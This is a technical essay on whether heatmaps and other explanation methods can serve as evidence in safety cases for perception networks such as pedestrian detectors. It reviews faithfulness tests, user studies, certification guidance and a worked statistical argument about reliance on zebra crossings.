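A dishonest developer could also alter a trained network to make its heatmaps misleading. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) showed that such changes can affect the heatmaps for an entire validation set while reducing accuracy by only about 2%. The manipulation worked against several explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, which had passed the randomisation test.

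Heo and colleagues describe a developer who finds that a model relies on a person's race and, instead of fixing the model, alters it to hide this from a regulator. A carmaker's supplier could similarly hide a detector's reliance on zebra crossings. An accuracy test would reveal little, and the regulator would have no heatmaps from the original model for comparison. A second explanation method may not help either, because Heo and colleagues found that a network altered to mislead one method often misled others too.

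An assessor who did not build the network should therefore not rely on heatmaps that the developer supplies. The assessor needs access to the final weights, or at least the ability to run the network on images they choose, so that they can cover the region a heatmap highlights. If the detector's score hardly changes, the heatmap is probably wrong, whether by accident or by design. Such tests do not replace access to the internals, because a dormant feature can stay hidden from any test that does not activate it.

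Some explanations are easier to check than others. In *XAudit*, Yadav and Moshkovitz (2022) study an auditor who sees only a model's answers and explanations because the model is confidential. They find counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would alter the answer, extremely helpful. The auditor can test one by making the change and running the model again. Their analysis covers linear models and decision trees, which are much simpler than perception networks.

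### Do heatmaps help people find errors?

To test whether people read explanations correctly, a study needs a task with a right answer, such as predicting the network's output or deciding whether that output is wrong. Ratings are easier to collect but don't measure this. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a heatmap gave them enough information and made them trust the classification, so a student who trusted a wrong classification would raise the score.

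*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses a more objective question. Its 200 participants saw images with at least two kinds of object and had to say which class a heatmap explained. But people can answer by naming the highlighted object, so the test measures how clearly a heatmap points to an object, not whether people understand the network.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) measured the accuracy of people working with a model. Experts who saw explanations based on named concepts were right 75% of the time, and those who also saw heatmaps were right 81.7% of the time. The 6.7-point difference would be useful if real, but it may be due to chance (p = 0.09). Reliably detecting a difference of that size (with 80% power) would take about 590 independent decisions in each group, and more if each person makes several.

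In the same paper's study of lay people, model accuracy mattered most, which the paper takes as a sign that they trusted the model too much. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) calls the evidence for relying on heatmaps thin and cites a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model. These results fit the earlier study of dog-breed classifiers, where the typical participant did not reject a faulty network even after seeing its heatmaps.

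Overall accuracy can hide over-trust. Suppose people review 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and heatmaps make them more willing to accept any output:

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 855 of 900 | 891 of 900 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correct judgements | 89.5% | 91.1% |

In this example, heatmaps improve overall accuracy but halve the number of errors that people catch. A study for a safety case should therefore report results separately for correct and incorrect outputs. Its participants should also resemble the people who will use the heatmaps, because engineers who debug detectors every day may read them differently from clinicians or students.

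### Guarding against selective evidence

Developers can also mislead readers, or themselves, by choosing which heatmaps to show. If only 5% of the heatmaps for 2,000 test images look convincing, the developers still have 100 convincing examples to present.

Fixed sampling prevents this. The developers write down how they will select the images, for example 200 at random from each class and distance range, and then show every heatmap in the sample. *AtomEx* does something similar for classes. Its main results come from hand-picked, familiar categories, so it repeats the test with the same procedure on twenty more classes drawn at random.

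Blind rating can reduce the influence of raters' expectations on their judgments. The 65 graduate students saw heatmaps from three differently trained networks in random order, without knowing which network each came from. For a safety case, developers could mix in heatmaps from a network with random weights and check whether raters approve these less often than heatmaps from the trained network.

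Developers should also set the criteria in advance, including the explanation method, the layer and the result that counts as a failure. Suppose a team tries five methods on four layers each, and each combination has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64$$

A team that shows only the successful combination would report a 5% risk of a false pass when the real risk is 64%. If the developers need to change the method after seeing the results, they can record the failed attempts and repeat the test on new images.

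## Which claims in a safety case can explanation evidence support?

An explanation's value as evidence in a safety case depends on the claim. Even a faithful, stable and honestly selected heatmap is the wrong kind of evidence for some claims. For example, it can't support the claim that heavy rain never delays braking, because a map of important pixels contains no information about rain or braking.

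### Matching explanations to the standards

Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA turned clauses from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 into 19 criteria for explanation evidence. The criteria cover seven stages, from hazard identification to incident investigation. For each criterion, the team asked whether a method's type of output could meet it even with the best implementation.

ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain of cause and effect much like the one in ISO 21448. The corresponding criterion requires an explanation to show a directed path from an input condition to hazardous behaviour. SHAP's ranked list of features and heatmaps both fail this criterion because neither shows directed links from cause to effect.

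| Method | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model (a graph whose arrows stand for causes) | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanations | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Reasons written out by the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Grad-CAM fails the most criteria and is admissible at only one stage, model verification. SHAP is also admissible when developers define safety requirements.

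To compare the stages, Priyadershi and colleagues gave two points for each criterion that a method satisfies and one for each that it partly satisfies. They then calculated how far the better of the two causal methods leads the best of the other four:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{best causal score}-\text{best other score}}{\text{maximum score}}$$

Hazard identification has four criteria, so the maximum score is 8. The structural causal model scores 8 and the best other method scores 3, a lead of 62.5%. The lead is 50% for data management and for incident investigation. Causal methods have no advantage at the other four stages. The team considers causal methods necessary wherever the lead is at least 30%, and any threshold up to 50% would select the same three stages.

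### Association and intervention

The rubric is based on computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between association, which means that two things occur together, and intervention, which concerns what happens when somebody changes one of them.

Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night, whether or not they carry umbrellas. In the test set, 80% of the people with umbrellas appear at night, compared with 20% of the people without. The detector then misses 16.4% of the people with umbrellas and 5.6% of the others. Umbrellas are associated with misses, but removing them would not prevent any misses.

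Priyadershi and colleagues class SHAP, Grad-CAM and written reasons as associational and conclude that no amount of engineering can make them answer questions about interventions. This is too strict for Grad-CAM in one respect, because a gradient gives the change in the score if an activation were changed slightly, which is a small intervention on the network. But a heatmap does not connect the score to causes outside the image, such as the weather, or to what the vehicle does after the network's output, so it cannot supply the whole causal chain that hazard identification needs.

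The verdicts also depend on how the team read the standards. Where a standard calls for causal evidence, they took this to mean evidence about interventions in Pearl's sense, although engineers often use "causal" for any well-reasoned account. They acknowledge that other readings would give criteria less favourable to causal methods. They also did all the scoring themselves, and scored Grad-CAM without running it. They plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring.

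A good score doesn't show whether the output is correct, since a causal graph with wrong arrows still satisfies the criterion for a directed path. In the team's own trial, they altered 1,996 driving clips in seven ways, such as adding fog or darkness, and fitted a causal model to the results. In its main version, the model connected only three of the seven alterations to changes in the planned path. When the team used the model to diagnose which alteration was responsible, it was right 30.4% of the time, while always naming the most common alteration would have been right 30.8% of the time.

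Simply comparing the altered clips with the originals revealed an effect for all seven. This was a good experiment, since Priyadershi and colleagues had made the alterations themselves on the same clips, but they present it as correlational evidence that outperformed a causal method.

SHAP placed the responsible alteration among its top five features in 52.9% of the silent failures, in which the path moved by more than a metre but the model's written reasons stayed the same. In one such case, SHAP ranked the cause, a change in brightness, eighth. The misses may be due to the separate statistical model SHAP was explaining, which accounted for only about 12% of the variation in the path, rather than to SHAP itself.

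From these results, the team argues that an inadmissible method can still be useful for screening. It can suggest possible triggering conditions or help engineers decide which failures to investigate first, as long as nobody presents it as the main causal evidence. Clustering failures by their heatmaps counts as screening because the engineer still has to test the suspected cause.

### What the guidance says about explanations

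According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024), ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a network bases its decisions on relevant data or on artefacts. Developers can make the result a pass/fail criterion. ISO/PAS 8800 lists explainability among the safety-related properties of AI.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is less demanding. It combines a six-stage procedure with reusable argument patterns, and treats interpretability as a softer constraint that developers can make a safety requirement only if they link it to a safety outcome. Borg and colleagues could therefore follow the whole process for SMIRK without producing any explanations.

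For projects that do need explanations, *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a separate pattern. Its top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. Three claims support it, about the method, the context and the format. The claim about the method has two parts: the method must give the right type of explanation, and it must be faithful to the model.

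Their example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One network divides a scan of the retina into types of tissue, and a second network uses the resulting map to suggest a diagnosis. The table applies the same pattern to a heatmap review of a pedestrian detector.

| Claim | Eye disease system | Heatmap review of a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Right method | The tissue map shows the step between scan and diagnosis | The heatmap explains one box's score and has passed faithfulness tests on this detector |
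| Right context (time, setting and audience) | With every diagnosis, in the clinic, for eye specialists | Before release, in the test laboratory, for safety engineers |
| Right format | A map that matches how specialists normally work | The heatmap next to the image and the score |

Ward and Habli regard the tissue map as faithful by definition, because it is part of the system and not an approximation of it. That is true of the step between the networks, but the specialist still can't see why the first network labelled an area as damaged, or how the second network used that label.

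The pattern's main limitation is that its top claim is about interpretability, not safety. A detector that relies on zebra crossings could satisfy the claim with perfect heatmaps and still be dangerous. Some developers want explanations for reasons other than safety, and *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) extends structured arguments to goals such as fairness and explainability. In a safety case, however, the developer has to add an argument that links interpretability to safety. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) places explanations within a safety argument and concludes that they are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety.

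The purpose also determines when people need an explanation. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards, perhaps for legal reasons, with one that cannot allow any accident and so needs to predict the model's behaviour. Ward and Habli suggest that an autonomous vehicle may need to explain itself only after an incident. The NVIDIA rubric does not accept Grad-CAM at that stage, because investigators have to separate the root cause from its symptoms. A heatmap of the last image before a crash could show them that the network responded to a reflection, but they would need other evidence to establish why, and whether the wrong output caused the crash.

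### Can explanations help with certification?

In certification, an independent body checks whether a product meets a standard. Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts who knew both explainable AI and certification. All came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks. The interviews therefore show a range of informed opinions but not how common each one is.

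The experts said explanations had helped them during development to find errors, check whether a model was plausible and understand their data. They disagreed about the role of explanations in certification. Some expected them to have little influence, either because limits on measured performance already exist or because explanations of complex systems cannot be robust and complete enough. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that a tool that exposes defects should be part of certification, but even they saw it as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost all the experts doubted that anyone can truly measure explainability, at least without user studies.

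Two experts pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence conforms to the standard but assume that the evidence itself is correct. An explanation method can produce incorrect evidence even when everyone involved is honest. Either the manufacturer has to guarantee that the explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or certifiers have to learn how to examine the method. Faithfulness tests would at least give certifiers results to examine.

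Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, are much more optimistic and call explainability "a core scientific instrument for certifying and auditing AI systems". They compare it to inspecting a structure. Accuracy tells an engineer how well a model did on past tests, whereas an explanation can show whether it relies on physically meaningful features. If it does, they argue, it is more likely to work in new situations. They propose three elements for certification:

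- comparing explanations with physical laws and other established knowledge;
- checking whether explanations stay stable under unusual conditions;
- treating inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain.

They also warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding and need validation of their own. Their article proposes a framework but does not report a system that was certified this way.

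Both positions treat explanations as an addition to performance tests, and they differ mainly in how much an expert can learn by comparing an explanation with existing knowledge. Vinuesa and colleagues work on problems such as airflow, where a model that violates the conservation of mass is certainly wrong. There is no comparable law for how much a pedestrian detector should rely on a person's legs. The third element has also had mixed results in driving, where the heatmap monitor ThirdEye did well in its first study but worse than ensembles in a later one. Explanations therefore seem more promising for certifying physical models than for certifying road perception.

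### Current positions in aviation and rail

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposed framework covers explainability, technical robustness, human oversight and ways to reduce safety risks. The level of assurance depends on how much authority the AI system has and how much it affects safety.

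The rules were still a proposal in September 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

In EASA's technical work, Cima and colleagues examined explainability for two separate purposes, "learning assurance", which covers how developers train and verify a network, and interaction between people and machines. In its guidance for systems that assist or cooperate with people, EASA puts explanations for development and for analysis after operation under AI assurance. Heatmaps of a detector's test images would belong in that category.

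A heatmap shown to a pilot would have a different purpose and need different evidence, since EASA warns that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little. In June 2026, the agency extended its guidance to advanced automation, including operations with no human user present. Explanations can then be used only before and after the operation, because nobody is there to read them during it.

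Rail has less guidance. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, note that the European software standard EN 50716 mentions AI but doesn't explain when developers may use it or how to certify it. They suggest explanations could help with traceability. Developers would divide the operational design domain into many small ones, specify the correct behaviour in each and illustrate it with examples. An explanation method would then identify the parts of the network that help produce this behaviour.

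This could restore some of the link between requirements and implementation that neural networks lack, as Thomas and Conrad suggest. But it would trace only the parts that are active in the examples, so it would miss a harmful feature that is inactive in all of them.

The German project safe.trAIn is developing a safety case for a driverless regional train. Its argument rests on suitable development processes, redundancy in the system's design, sufficient understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) applies its method to this train. The paper gives "lack of explainability" as an example of a safety concern, and its method breaks each concern down until developers can state requirements that are either true or false.

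Some of these requirements set a numerical limit. Others rely on judgement, such as a requirement that a certain number of independent experts have approved the reasons for a design choice. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a numerical limit for one component can create false confidence if nobody has worked out how it affects the whole system. "The heatmaps look plausible" would not qualify as a requirement under their method, because two reviewers could disagree and both be right.

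### An argument for one pedestrian detector

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, likewise define a claim as a statement that is true or false. The following invented example applies this definition to a detector for emergency braking. Its engineers worry that it recognises pedestrians partly by the zebra crossing beneath them, in which case it might miss people who cross elsewhere. They make this claim:

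*When version 4 of the detector finds a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, in daylight and within 50 metres, removing the crossing from the image makes it lose that pedestrian in at most 3% of cases.*

The engineers have 10,000 such detections, and a gradient method is fast enough to produce a heatmap for each. Before looking at any heatmaps, they decide to call a crossing "hot" if it receives at least 20% of the heat. They then take a random sample of images with hot crossings and another of images without, edit the crossing out of each image, and run the detector again.

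| Crossing in the heatmap | Detections | Edited images | Pedestrians lost | Share lost | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 800 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 20.7% |
| Not hot | 9,200 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.72% |

Weighting each result by the size of its group gives the overall share:

$$0.08\times15\%+0.92\times0.2\%\approx1.4\%$$

The same calculation with the upper limits gives 2.3%. Each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. The result is below 3%, so it supports the claim.

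This conclusion doesn't depend on the heatmaps being faithful. If they were pure noise, the two groups would lose pedestrians at about the same rate, and the weighted average would still be valid. A simple random sample of 1,200 images would have given a similar upper limit.

The heatmaps did help the engineers find lost pedestrians to study. About 87% of the detections that depend on the crossing are in the small group with hot crossings, so the engineers found 32 lost pedestrians, where a plain random sample would have produced about 17. They can look for what these cases have in common and add similar scenes without crossings to the training set.

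The engineers also used heatmaps to choose the crossing as the cue to test. They looked at a random sample of maps, listed everything outside the pedestrian that was often highlighted, and planned an editing test for each item. If the maps failed to highlight bus stops, the engineers would not plan a test for them. The choice of cues therefore depends on the explanation method, and the safety case needs further claims to support it.

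Schwalbe gives three conditions for any method that produces evidence. The method must be appropriate, meaning that in theory it measures what is needed. It must also be known to work, and the engineers must have applied it correctly.

| Condition | Backing claim | Support | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | The heatmap shows what contributed to the score of this one box | The method keeps the gradient at each position, as ODAM does | Heat spills over from a second pedestrian, or saturated evidence stays blank |
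| Known to work | The heatmaps reflect what this detector computes | Tests with randomised weights, deleted pixels and simulated scenes with a known cue | The tests used a different network, or a plain rectangle did just as well |
| Correctly applied | The engineers followed a written procedure on the version that will run in the vehicle | An assessor reproduces a sample of the heatmaps from the final weights | Somebody changed the layer after seeing the results, or the vehicle uses a compressed version |

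Ordinary Grad-CAM would probably fail the first condition in a busy street, because it averages the gradients.

### Doubts about the claim itself

Even if all three backing claims hold, the editing test can overstate the detector's dependence on crossings, because repainted asphalt, like the holes in a deletion test, can itself confuse the detector. As a control, the engineers can repaint an equally large patch of plain road. If the detector also loses 1% of the pedestrians after this edit, much of the measured effect comes from the editing. The test can also understate the dependence, which is more dangerous. This happens if faint stripes remain after editing and the detector still uses them.

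Redundant cues can hide a detector's dependence on them, as in occlusion maps. If either a crossing or a pedestrian traffic light is enough to support a detection, the detector will pass a test that removes only one of them. The engineers should therefore also remove combinations of cues that often appear together.

The most serious gap is that the claim, as worded, covers only pedestrians the detector found. The 10,000 detections exclude anyone it missed because there was no crossing. Only an ordinary test on labelled pedestrians can close this gap. Suppose the detector misses 40 of 1,000 pedestrians on crossings and 65 of 1,000 elsewhere, at similar distances and in similar light. The difference is 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 4.5. Both miss rates are below SMIRK's limit of 7%, but the detector does worse where there is no crossing, even though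 the editing test supported the claim.

This comparison doesn't prove that the lack of a crossing causes the misses, since people away from crossings may more often step out from between parked cars. To test this, the engineers can render the same missed pedestrians in a simulator with and without a crossing.

### What tests and monitors still have to show

The argument about crossings supports a narrow claim about one possible weakness. The claim that the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians needs separate evidence. For performance claims, Schwalbe adds conditions, including a correct metric, statistical significance, representative test data, and assumptions about the environment and the rest of the system.

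Representative data matter most for people who rarely appear in the test set. If the detector finds all of 42 independently sampled wheelchair users, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate for this group is at most 7%:

$$0.93^{42}\approx0.047$$

If the network misses one wheelchair user, the same claim requires test images of at least 66 wheelchair users. No heatmap can replace these images, because a feature that responds only to wheelchairs can respond to some of them and not to the rest.

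Thomas and Conrad expect measures within the learned component to achieve only a low level of safety integrity, which is not enough for most safety-critical uses. They recommend pairing the component with conventional software that checks its outputs, combining several dissimilar networks, comparing the results with maps and monitoring for unfamiliar inputs. They report that safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. If a camera system misses 7% of people and a second sensor misses 10%, both miss the same person 0.7% of the time, provided their errors are independent. The safety case has to support that assumption with joint tests. If both sensors do badly in fog, for example, they will miss the same people much more often.

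After release, engineers can also test the claim about crossings by monitoring the system on the road. The second sensor can flag people the camera system missed, and engineers can compare how often this happens on and off crossings. The safety case should state in advance how large a difference would make them withdraw the claim. It should also require them to repeat the argument whenever they retrain the detector, because the heatmaps and editing tests apply only to version 4.
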